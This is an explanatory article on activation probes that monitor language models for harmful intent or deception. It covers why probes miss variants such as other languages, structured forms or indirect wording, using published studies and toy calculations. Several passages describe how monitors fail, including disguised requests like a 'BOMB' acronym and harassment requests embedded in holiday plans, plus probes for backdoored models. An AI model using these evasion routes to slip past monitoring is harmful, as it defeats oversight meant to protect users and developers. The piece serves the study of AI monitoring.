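# Monitoring Probes That Detect Only Some Variants of a Safety-Relevant Concept

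## What is a monitoring probe, and what counts as a variant?

A monitoring probe is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal activity while the model processes text. It raises an alarm when that activity points to a concept its developers want to watch for, such as harmful intent or deception. Developers build a probe from examples of the concept, which might be mostly in English and mostly direct questions. The concept can later appear in a form that the examples did not include.

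A user who wants help breaking into a neighbour's email account can ask in English ("How do I hack my neighbour's email account?") or in Swahili ("Ninawezaje kudukua akaunti ya barua pepe ya jirani yangu?"). The user can also write the request as a structured form with fields for the task, the target and the owner's consent, and enter "none" for consent. Or the user can ask indirectly, by remarking that the neighbour would never notice someone else reading her mail and wondering what that person would have to do first. All four versions ask for the same help. Whether one probe detects all four depends on how the model represents them internally and on which of them the developers had examples of when they built the probe.

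### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and from the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the result to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token.

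In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) read activations from Beam, a language model made by their company, Reflection AI. Each activation is a list of 5,120 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions. A direction can be pictured as an arrow in that space. For some concepts, the activations of texts that contain the concept lie further along a certain direction than those of texts that do not, so a very simple classifier can tell them apart.

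### Building a linear probe

The simplest classifier of this sort is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the usual way to find the weights. Developers collect texts, label each one harmful or harmless, run them through the model and record the activations at one chosen layer. They then fit a logistic regression, which adjusts the weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is near 1 for harmful examples and near 0 for harmless ones, where h is the activation and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1.

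A second method needs no fitting. Developers average the activations of the harmful examples to get μ_harmful, average those of the harmless examples to get μ_harmless, and take the direction from one average to the other:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The division gives v a length of 1. The score of a new text x is the projection of its activation onto this direction, s(x) = h(x)·v. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with the harmful average at (4, 3) and the harmless average at (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). A new text with activation (3, 2) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, which is closer to the harmful average's score of 4.8 than to the harmless average's −0.2.

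Contrasts of this kind can work with very little material. Researchers at Anthropic built probes from pairs of texts as simple as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They tested these probes on models they had trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. The scores separated misbehaviour from normal conduct almost perfectly, even though the pairs contained no information about the trigger.

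A probe scores each token in a request and then has to combine those scores into one. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six ways of doing this on the open model Llama-3.3-70B, reading from layer 31 of 80. Methods that used every token, such as a plain average or an average with learned weights, did best, while using only the last token did consistently badly. Some newer probes are not linear. The one that Alfano and colleagues built has about 350,000 adjustable parameters and keeps a memory of earlier tokens as the conversation proceeds.

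### From scores to alarms

The developer must also choose a threshold, the score above which the probe raises an alarm. Recall is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Researchers often report a third figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

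A probe can have a perfect AUROC and still miss most harmful requests. In the invented example below, the developers looked only at English requests and set the threshold at 3.0.

| Language | Scores of harmless requests | Scores of harmful requests | AUROC | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.2, 0.9, 1.4, 1.8, 2.3 | 3.4, 3.9, 4.2, 4.8, 5.1 | 1.0 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
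| Swahili | −0.8, −0.3, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 | 1.3, 1.9, 2.2, 2.7, 3.2 | 1.0 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Within each language, every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one. But the Swahili scores are all lower, and the probe misses four of the five harmful Swahili requests. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 would catch them but also flag three of the five harmless English requests. Pooling the two languages mostly hides this problem, because the AUROC over all twenty requests is still 0.95.

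Gaps of this size occur in practice. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested whether probes on the open model Qwen2.5-7B could predict when the model, working as a software agent, would follow instructions that an attacker had planted in its tool results. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 over individual runs, but at a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe run. Another probe, with a threshold meant for 10% false alarms, raised them in 18.7% of cases. The sample is small, and each case bundled ten attempts at the same task, which is a harsher test than a single run. The gap was smaller on the high-stakes data of McKenzie and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.94 and a recall of 50%. The threshold there was stricter than necessary, since only 1% of harmless cases raised an alarm against a budget of 5%.

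Gao calculates that a probe with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each check of a harmless task has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks, assuming the checks are independent. Developers who monitor long conversations therefore need thresholds strict enough to keep the false-alarm rate for each check very low. At strict thresholds, even a small drop in scores greatly reduces recall.

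The false positive rate also depends on which harmless examples the testers choose. Easy negatives, such as a question about soup recipes, look nothing like harmful requests, while hard negatives resemble them, as when someone asks how to get back into their own email account after losing the password. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, keep separate test sets for the two kinds. The rates can differ widely. At the same setting, the probe of Alfano and colleagues flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in their main test set, which includes many borderline cases about computer security, and 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. A low false positive rate on easy negatives is weak evidence that a probe detects harm, because a probe that responded only to the topic of hacking would also rarely flag them.

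### Why developers use probes

The main attraction of probes is that they need little extra computation, because they reuse activations the monitored model has already computed. The alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the conversation and judges it. Running one on every exchange can take nearly as much computation as running the monitored model. McKenzie and colleagues report that probes use about a million times less computation than text monitors of similar accuracy. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no added computation. A probe can also score each token as it arrives, which leaves time to intervene before the answer is complete.

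Probes used to be less accurate than text monitors, but that is changing for specialised probes. Alfano and colleagues trained a probe on over a million labelled stretches of conversation about computer security. It caught 93.1% of harmful stretches in the test set, while a text monitor running on Kimi K3, a large model from Moonshot AI, caught 72.7%. They had calibrated both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model working from a single prompt, and the probe also flagged more of the harmless stretches in the test set (10.8% against 7.2%). With one extra graphics processor for the probe, the monitored model's output slowed by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

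By late 2026, several large developers had moved probes from research into working systems. Kramár and colleagues report that Google uses misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design that combines linear probes with separate classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges on for a closer check. Over one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. This false positive rate does not measure how much harmful traffic the probe misses in any given language or format. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the system that monitors the company's internal traffic, ahead of a reviewing model and an investigating agent.

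In this arrangement, a probe's misses matter more than its false alarms, because a false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation, while a harmful exchange that the probe misses may never reach the stronger monitor behind it.

### How well a probe can generalise

McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe that works well beyond its training data. It detects "high-stakes" interactions, meaning those in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. This concept is wider than harmful intent and includes a patient's medical question as well as a threat. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote all the training data, varying the tone, length, language and style of the requests. In a first attempt, particular words made the examples' labels easy to guess, so the researchers filtered out examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort too easily.

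They then tested the probe on six outside datasets, including medical transcripts, conversations about mental health and records of tool use. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, but at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases and the best text monitor only 55%. As few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting noticeably improved the probe's ranking of cases.

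McKenzie and colleagues also wrote about a hundred difficult prompts by hand. Humour sometimes lowered the score of a high-stakes request, as did respectable vocabulary, such as in a prompt that argued for "responsible money laundering". A request for ways to harass people also scored lower when it was embedded in plans for a holiday in Barcelona. A harmless question about collecting a food delivery was flagged because it contained the word "emergency". These single cases give no error rates, but they show that changes of wording could move the score a long way even though the training data had been deliberately varied.

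### What counts as a variant

A variant is one form in which a concept can appear. A request can vary in language, format or wording, and deception can vary in kind, such as telling a lie or leaving out a fact that matters. The concept must stay the same across variants. The Swahili sentence is therefore a variant of the hacking request despite sharing almost no words with the English, while the similarly worded question about one's own lost password is not. Transfer is how well a probe trained on some variants works on variants absent from its training data.

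The definition is easiest to apply to translations, where an experimenter can keep the request fixed and change only the language. It is harder to apply to deception, since researchers may disagree on whether a lie and a strategic omission are one concept or two. Comparisons between existing datasets are even harder to interpret. With the same setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 94.7% of harmful requests inside long agent sessions but 78.7% of standalone harmful requests in a public test set. The topics and the people who wrote the requests also differed, so we can't tell from these two figures how much of the drop is due to format.

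A probe can fail on a new variant in two ways. The ranking can break down, so that harmful requests no longer outscore harmless ones and the AUROC falls. Or the ranking can stay intact while all the scores shift, as in the Swahili row of the table, in which case the failure shows up only in the recall at the old threshold. Which of these happens depends on what the model's activations for the different variants have in common. Most of the direct evidence on this comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are probably much smaller than the models Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are monitoring.

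## Do models detect variants separately before merging them?

Models sometimes detect variants separately before merging them. The clearest example comes from an image model in which researchers traced the connections from layer to layer. The evidence from language models is less complete. Some units respond to a concept only in certain languages or only for certain kinds of harm, while others respond across many languages or kinds of harm. But the studies of harmful requests in different languages have not traced how the more specific units feed into the more general ones.

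### The dog-head circuit

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. About a hundred of these categories are dog breeds, so many of its neurons respond to parts of dogs. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of earlier neurons by weights, adds the results, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero otherwise. An earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

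InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in photographs separately before merging them. Over three layers, it has two mirrored pathways, one for each direction, which inhibit each other at each step. Both pathways then excite a further set of neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". The neurons in the two pathways are variant-specific units, because each responds to only one form of the concept, and the later neurons are merged units.

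A simplified version shows what the inhibition does. Let l and r be the strength of the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and suppose that

L = max(0, l − r), R = max(0, r − l), U = L + R

where L and R are variant-specific units and U is the merged unit. A left-facing head with l = 5 and r = 1 gives L = 4, R = 0 and U = 4. Its mirror image gives L = 0, R = 4 and again U = 4. If the evidence for both is equally strong, all three units are at zero. The real circuit is less tidy, but Olah and colleagues note that it also behaves partly like an exclusive "or".

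Several details suggest that the network responds to how features are arranged, rather than just detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. For example, some neurons respond to a head together with a neck, and they detect the head only on the correct side.

However, Olah and colleagues mention that parts of the head also influence the later neurons more directly, without going through the left or right pathway. A merged unit can therefore receive some of its input from variant-specific units and some from elsewhere. They worked out the circuit by reading its weights and had not yet tested their account by editing them. They describe unioning over cases as one of several patterns that recur in the networks they studied, but the dog heads are the only example they set out.

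### Shared and language-specific features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train auxiliary networks that describe a model's activity in terms of features, each meant to stand for one concept. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using an auxiliary network with 30 million features. With this network, the researchers can estimate how strongly each feature influences later ones, and then check these estimates by suppressing or strengthening features in the model itself.

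One experiment used prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features that seemed to carry the meaning regardless of language, 20 were active in all three prompts. The researchers then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in the right language each time. The shared features evidently affected the model's answer, although the replacement had to be six times its natural strength.

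Lindsey and colleagues also compared paragraphs with their translations, dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. This overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle, so the model moves from language-specific features to shared ones, then back to language-specific ones as it prepares its output. This fits separate detection followed by merging, but the early stage may consist mainly of recognising words. In the French prompt, for instance, the model had to assemble the word "contraire" from several tokens before the shared features became active, which is less than a full French pathway for the concept of opposites.

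The overlap was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. Most studies of multilingual safety use models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If the difference between larger and smaller models holds generally, these models may represent languages more separately than the largest models do.

### From specific harms to a general feature

The same paper's closest match to a union over cases involves kinds of harm. Lindsey and colleagues traced the incoming connections of a feature that responds to many sorts of harmful request. They found features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in the context of hacking, that respond mostly in ordinary web text. These specific features activate the general ones, which respond mostly when a user asks a chat assistant for something harmful. The general features then activate features for refusing.

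Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm from general training text, and that later training as an assistant connects them. They mention as support that auxiliary networks trained only on general text contained very few refusal features.

One of their examples shows what happens when the specific step fails. A user gave the model a phrase whose initials spell "BOMB" and asked it to put the letters together and explain how to make one. The model wrote the word and began to give instructions before it refused. When a user asks directly, features for "bomb" and "make" activate features for making a bomb, which in turn activate the general harmful-request features. In the disguised request, the two most relevant harm features reached only about 30% and 10% of their usual strength on the word "BOMB".

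The researchers then activated a feature for making a bomb at that point. The general harm features became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Strengthening features for the word "bomb" in general never raised the chance of refusal above 6%. The general harm features therefore depended on a more specific feature that the disguised wording had not triggered.

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* gives similar evidence from Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. The researchers used borderline prompts that the model normally answered. When they strengthened a feature for infectious disease during a question about laboratory work, the model refused, and the wording of its refusal fitted that topic.

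The merging in Claude 3.5 Haiku seems only partial. Across 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features consistently contributed to refusals, and they formed loose groups rather than a single detector. We don't know how common this arrangement is. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes.

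### Safety neurons in different languages

In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched open models with about 8 billion parameters for the neurons that matter for refusing harmful requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. They define a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix in a model's attention layers, which move information between tokens.

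They measured each neuron's effect by how far the model's output changed when they disabled it. In each layer, they listed the 3% of neurons with the largest effect on harmful prompts that the model had refused, and the 3% with the largest effect on harmless prompts. A language's monolingual safety neurons are on its harmful list but not its harmless list. Its shared safety neurons are those also in the English set. The shared neurons for Thai can therefore differ from those for Bengali, and neither group has to respond in every language.

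Zhang and colleagues tested these neurons by disabling them and measuring the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. On AdvBench-x, a set of harmful requests in several languages, disabling the monolingual safety neurons of Qwen3-8B raised the rate from 15.6% to 41.5%. Disabling the same number of random neurons left it nearly unchanged, at 15.4%. Disabling only the shared neurons raised the rate from 18.1% to 27.6%.

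Zhang and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable, but the average for monolingual neurons includes English and the average for shared neurons does not. We can still limit how much English could affect the comparison, because attack success in English cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points. Subtracting 100 points from the total rise across the seven languages therefore gives a minimum for the total rise across the other six.

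| Model | Test set | Rise with monolingual neurons disabled, seven languages | Minimum rise in the six languages other than English | Rise with only shared neurons disabled, same six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench-x | 25.9 | 13.5 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | 32.6 | 21.3 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench-x | 36.8 | 26.2 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MultiJail | 36.0 | 25.3 | 5.7 |

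The effects are not similar in size, even on the assumption most favourable to the claim. For Llama, disabling the shared neurons produced less than a quarter of the minimum rise from disabling all the monolingual ones. This suggests that the language-specific neurons help the model refuse, whereas Zhang and colleagues think they handle surface features of the language. However, the comparison includes no run with only the language-specific neurons disabled. The effect of disabling both groups may also differ from the sum of their separate effects, since a model might cope with losing either group but not both.

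Zhang and colleagues also report that languages with more safety neurons are better protected, which is hard to reconcile with their own overlap figures. In Qwen3-8B, 94.2% of the neurons on the harmless list for English are also on the harmful list, compared with 90.8% for Bengali. Each list contains 3% of the model's neurons, so about 0.17% of its neurons are safety neurons for English and about 0.28% for Bengali, yet the model refuses much less reliably in Bengali.

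A later study, with some of the same researchers, gives shared neurons a much larger role. Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, define a neuron as one number in the output of a feed-forward projection, which processes each token separately. They scored each neuron by how much more strongly it responds to unsafe prompts than to safe ones, and kept the top 5,000 in each of six languages. The neurons on all six lists, which they call the safety kernel, make up about a fifth of each list in Qwen3-8B and about a quarter in Llama-3.1-8B.

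The comparison on MultiJail, another multilingual set of harmful requests, uses the same languages throughout. Disabling every neuron on each language's list in Qwen3-8B raised attack success from 16.4% to 76.8%. Disabling the kernel alone raised it to 69.1%, and disabling random neurons raised it to only 17.6%. The results for Llama were similar. Xie and colleagues also recorded the kernel's average activity while a model was refusing in English and Chinese, then added that activity while the model processed requests in other languages. This lowered attack success in Qwen3-8B from 20.2% to 12.0%. The kernel evidently helps the model refuse across languages.

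The result is weaker evidence about the neurons outside the kernel. Once the kernel is disabled, refusals already fail for about 70% of harmful requests, so disabling more neurons may have little further effect. In English, the effect levels off at around 5,000 neurons. The language-specific neurons could therefore contribute to refusals in the intact model, even if disabling them after the kernel makes little difference.

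Partial sharing also appears when the variants include images. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports moderate overlap in vision-language models among the safety neurons for ten languages, and between those for harm conveyed mainly by images and those for harm conveyed mainly by text. Disabling the safety neurons in Qwen3-VL-8B raised attack success from 30.7% to 51.2% for image-based harm and from 19.6% to 58.4% for text-based harm.

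### How harm features and language features are entangled

Lists of important neurons do not show whether different neurons produce similar signals. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) examined this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using sparse autoencoders at every layer. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as the sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has an encoder, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the sum. In the Llama autoencoders, about 70 of 32,768 features are active at a time.

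Upadhyaya and Sikdar translated questions about harmful or unethical uses of technology into seven other languages and put them to each model. Three other language models judged whether the answers were harmful. For each language and layer, the researchers selected the five features that best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a harmless one, and the five that best identified the language.

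They compared lists of features in two ways. The Jaccard overlap of lists A and B is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two lists of five with one feature in common contain nine different features, so their overlap is 1/9, or 0.11. The decoder cosine similarity compares directions instead. The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For each feature in A, the researchers found the feature in B with the most similar direction, and they averaged the results:

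DecCos(A, B) = (1/5) Σ (highest cosine between feature a and any feature in B), summed over the five features a in A

Suppose the German list contains a feature with direction (1, 0) and the Russian list a different feature with direction (0.96, 0.28). The overlap is zero, but the cosine similarity is 0.96. The two features are active on different texts but push the activation in nearly the same direction. We would therefore expect low overlap with high similarity if a model detected harm separately in German and Russian and then wrote both results along similar directions, where later layers could read them.

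The published figures contain little of this pattern between languages. A feature on both lists counts as a perfect match, so it raises the cosine similarity by itself. With five features in each list, we can work out how many they have in common and how similar the others are. For Vietnamese and Chinese at layer 19, the results are:

| Model | Jaccard overlap | Features in common | Decoder cosine similarity | Average similarity of the other features |
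|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | 0 of 5 | 0.028 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.111 | 1 of 5 | 0.223 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.428 | 3 of 5 | 0.809 | 0.52 |

Random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions would have a similarity of roughly 0.02. So all the features in Llama, and all but one in Gemma, are separate and point in unrelated directions. Qwen is the only model whose unshared features point in noticeably similar directions, and even there, most of the similarity comes from features that the two languages share.

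In the early layers, hardly any feature predicts whether an answer will be harmful. The best predictors appear in the last third of the layers for almost every language and model. The overlap between different languages' harm features rises sharply in the middle layers. It then falls in Llama and Gemma but keeps rising in Qwen, where the overlap between Arabic and Russian reaches 0.52. English overlaps least with the other languages in the late layers of all three models.

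The lack of shared features in early layers is weak evidence that models detect variants separately. If no feature in those layers predicts harm, the top five features are nearly arbitrary, and arbitrary lists would rarely match across languages. The drop in sharing in the late layers of Llama and Gemma is more informative, because features there do predict harmful answers.

Within a single language, harm features and language features often point in partly similar directions, which Upadhyaya and Sikdar call entanglement. The average similarity in the late layers is about 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, but only about 0.1 in Gemma. For Hindi in Qwen, the similarity reaches 0.57, while the overlap is only 0.09. Most of these harm features are therefore not language features, but they carry some of the information that the text is in Hindi.

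Disabling the five Hindi harm features reduced harmful answers from 27% to 8% in Llama, from 51% to 20% in Qwen and from 11% to 8% in Gemma. Llama and Qwen also wrote noticeably less Hindi, while Gemma, which had low entanglement, wrote almost as much as before. In another experiment, replacing Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones cut the share of lines in Vietnamese by 61 percentage points in Qwen but hardly changed it in Llama.

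The entanglement is partial. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar repeated the Qwen experiment with features almost at right angles to the language features, the model kept writing in Vietnamese, but harmful answers fell by 2.4 percentage points instead of 4.0.

These features predict whether the model's answer will be harmful, and all the questions were potentially harmful. The features may therefore reflect the model's decision to comply, or the words it is about to write, more than its detection of a harmful request. Features tied to upcoming words would depend on the language even if the model had recognised the request the same way in every language.

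### Could the separation be an artefact?

A cutoff can exaggerate how separate two languages' neurons are. A neuron that ranks just inside the top 3% in English and just outside it in Bengali counts as specific to English, even if it is almost equally important in both. If importance scores in the two languages followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, about 40% of the neurons in the English top 3% would still be missing from the Bengali top 3%.

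The monolingual safety neurons of Zhang and colleagues are probably especially sensitive to small changes in the scores, because they are the less than 10% of the harmful list that remains after removing neurons also on the harmless list. The control with random neurons shows that the selected neurons matter for refusals as a group, but not that each one belongs to a particular language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar acknowledge that a list of five features per layer is a coarse approximation and that longer lists might show different patterns.

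The autoencoder can also create a split, because a larger dictionary tends to divide a broad feature into several narrow ones. A single harm signal could then appear as separate German and Russian features. But dictionary size alone does not explain the differences between the three models. Qwen shows the most sharing between languages even though it has the largest dictionary (about 115,000 features, compared with about 16,000 for Gemma, the smallest). The separation of English from the other languages is more doubtful, because the autoencoders for Llama and Qwen were trained on mostly English text, which may have given them unusually fine-grained features for English.

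One way to check is to look at the model's own neurons instead of autoencoder features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's feed-forward neurons describe its computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they built a method for tracing circuits through those neurons. If harm in German and harm in Russian still activated different neurons, the autoencoder could not be the cause of the difference. The result would still be somewhat ambiguous, because each neuron may not stand for a single concept even when the description is sparse.

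The different meanings of "neuron" make the results harder to combine. Zhang and colleagues study weights in attention layers, Xie and colleagues study outputs of feed-forward projections, and Shi and colleagues study intermediate values inside feed-forward layers. Shared neurons had a modest effect in the attention layers of Qwen3-8B and a very large one in its feed-forward layers. Both results could be correct if attention layers keep languages more separate than feed-forward layers do, but the gap could also come from the studies' different scores, cutoffs and sets of languages.

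A more direct test of unioning over cases would be to disable the neurons that respond to harm only in Bengali, then measure whether the shared neurons still respond to harmful requests in Bengali and in English. If their response fell only in Bengali, the Bengali-specific neurons would be feeding the shared ones, as the left and right pathways do in the dog-head circuit. If it stayed the same in both languages, the shared neurons would be getting their information from elsewhere.

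## Why would separate detection make a probe miss some variants?

If all the harmful examples in a probe's training data belong to one variant, and the model detects that variant with units specific to it, much of the probe's weight goes to units that stay inactive for other variants. A toy model with two or three numbers per activation illustrates when this makes the probe miss those variants. Its values are arbitrary.

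### Before the merge

Suppose a model detects harm in variant A with one unit and harm in variant B with another, much as the image network that Olah and colleagues studied detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately. At an early layer, harmful text in variant A has the activation (1, 0), harmful text in variant B has (0, 1), and harmless text has (0, 0).

Developers build a difference-of-means probe from harmful A texts and harmless texts. Its weights are the difference between the two means, (1, 0) − (0, 0) = (1, 0). We skip dividing by length because that would only rescale the scores. Harmful A texts score 1, but harmful B texts and harmless texts both score 0, so no threshold can separate them. The AUROC on B is 0.5 because every comparison between a harmful B text and a harmless text is a tie.

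The model does have the information needed to detect B, since a probe trained on B would have weights (0, 1) and make no mistakes. A probe trained on equal numbers of A and B would have weights (0.5, 0.5) and give both variants a score of 0.5. This is well above the threshold of 0.25, which is midway between the average scores of the two classes. But a few B examples are not enough. If they make up 10% of the harmful training texts, B scores 0.1, below the new midway threshold of 0.41. B scores above the midway threshold only when its share exceeds about 29%.

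### After the merge

A later layer now adds a merged unit that responds to both variants. The residual stream is a running sum, so it still carries the earlier signals unless some layer cancels them. Harmful A texts therefore have the activation (1, 0, 1), harmful B texts have (0, 1, 1), and harmless texts have (0, 0, 0). The results depend on the training mix:

| Harmful training texts | Weights | Score of A | Score of B | Midway threshold |
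|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% A, 10% B | (0.9, 0.1, 1) | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| 50% A, 50% B | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

When the probe is trained on A alone, B scores exactly at the threshold, even though it scores above all harmless text and so has an AUROC of 1. Adding a small share of B examples now helps much more than it did before the merge, because the merged unit already gives B a full point.

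Reading a late layer therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself. A probe with weights (0, 0, 1) would treat the variants equally, but the A-only data doesn't favour it over a probe that uses the first number or both, because the first and third numbers are identical in every training example. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large squared weights would divide the weight equally between the two.

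Whether the probe detects B depends on the strength of the merged signal. If the merged unit has the value m instead of 1, a probe trained on A gives A a score of 1 + m² and B a score of m², with a threshold of (1 + m²)/2. At m = 2, B scores 4 against a threshold of 2.5, so the probe detects it. At m = 0.5, B scores 0.25 against a threshold of 0.625, so the probe misses it. The probe can also miss B when merging is uneven. If A activates the merged unit fully but B only half as much, B's activation is (0, 1, 0.5) and it scores 0.5 against a threshold of 1.

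Real scores also vary from text to text. Suppose this variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the A-only probe, and the developers choose a threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts. The threshold is then 1.16, and the probe catches 95% of harmful A texts but 37% of harmful B texts. Its AUROC on B is still 0.92.

### How well the directions line up

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a general formula for this kind of transfer. Their running example is a network that sees squares and circles in red or blue. They take the direction from the average red circle to the average red square, u_red, and the corresponding direction for blue shapes, u_blue. The cosine between the two directions, α, is 1 if the network represents shape the same way in both colours. A probe trained on red shapes then misclassifies blue ones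 at a rate of about

error ≈ Φ(−α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ)

Here ‖u_blue‖ is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, and σ is the standard deviation of each blue shape's scores along the probe's direction. Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The error is 50% when α = 0, and when α is negative the probe does worse than guessing.

With variants in place of colours, the toy model has α = 0 before the merge and α = 1/2 after it. With the same random variation as above, the formula gives error rates after the merge of 16% for B and 2% for A. The formula assumes a threshold midway between the two classes in the new variant, which is 0.5 for B. At the threshold of 1 that suits A, the probe would miss half of the harmful B texts. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 helps considerably, but B's error rate is still higher than A's because the probe's direction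 only partly fits B.

The theory gives some reason to prefer late layers. Yang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear network, alignment moves steadily from its level in the input data towards its level in the last layer. Alignment rises with depth if the training targets are more consistent across contexts than the inputs. Small eight-layer image networks showed the same trend, but alignment in another image network levelled off well below 1.

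Yang and colleagues prove that two common types of non-linear step between layers, including the max(0, x) rule in the dog-head example, never increase a positive alignment and generally reduce it. The proof covers very wide networks with two layers, so it only suggests that the same happens in large language models.

### Four reasons for a miss

A probe can also miss a variant for reasons unrelated to separate units. Misses look the same in an alarm log whatever their cause, so developers need further tests to identify the cause.

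| Reason for the miss | Test that identifies it | Does it need variant-specific units? |
|---|---|---|
| The variant has a separate direction | A probe trained on the variant works, while the transferred one ranks cases badly | It follows directly from them |
| The direction is shared but scores are lower | AUROC holds, and a new threshold restores recall | No, but partial merging can cause it |
| The probe learned a surface cue | AUROC drops when hard negatives replace easy ones | No |
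| The model never computes the concept for the variant | A probe trained on the variant also fails | No |

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate difference-of-means direction for harm in each of five languages, using open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then compared the English direction with those for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For literal translations into Hausa, the direction was nearly orthogonal to the English one at layer 16 in versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, with cosines between −0.03 and 0.03.

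Separate directions would produce cosines near zero, but so would a model that computed nothing about harm in Hausa. The difference between two averages always gives a direction, which could reflect the prompts' topics or style. Oppong and colleagues also had native speakers rewrite the translated prompts to suit local culture. Within each language, the directions for the two versions were almost identical, with cosines above 0.95. We would expect this even if the directions had little to do with harm, because both calculations subtract the same harmless average and the paired prompts ask for similar things. Testing a Hausa-trained probe on hard negatives would be more informative about whether the model has a harm direction in Hausa.

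The main evidence that a probe can miss variants because they score lower comes from *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026), which tested open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A direction learned from widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages, but the harmful prompts scored lower. One or two labelled examples of each class in the new language were often enough to choose a better threshold. Moving the threshold would have helped very little if the model had used an unrelated direction for each language.

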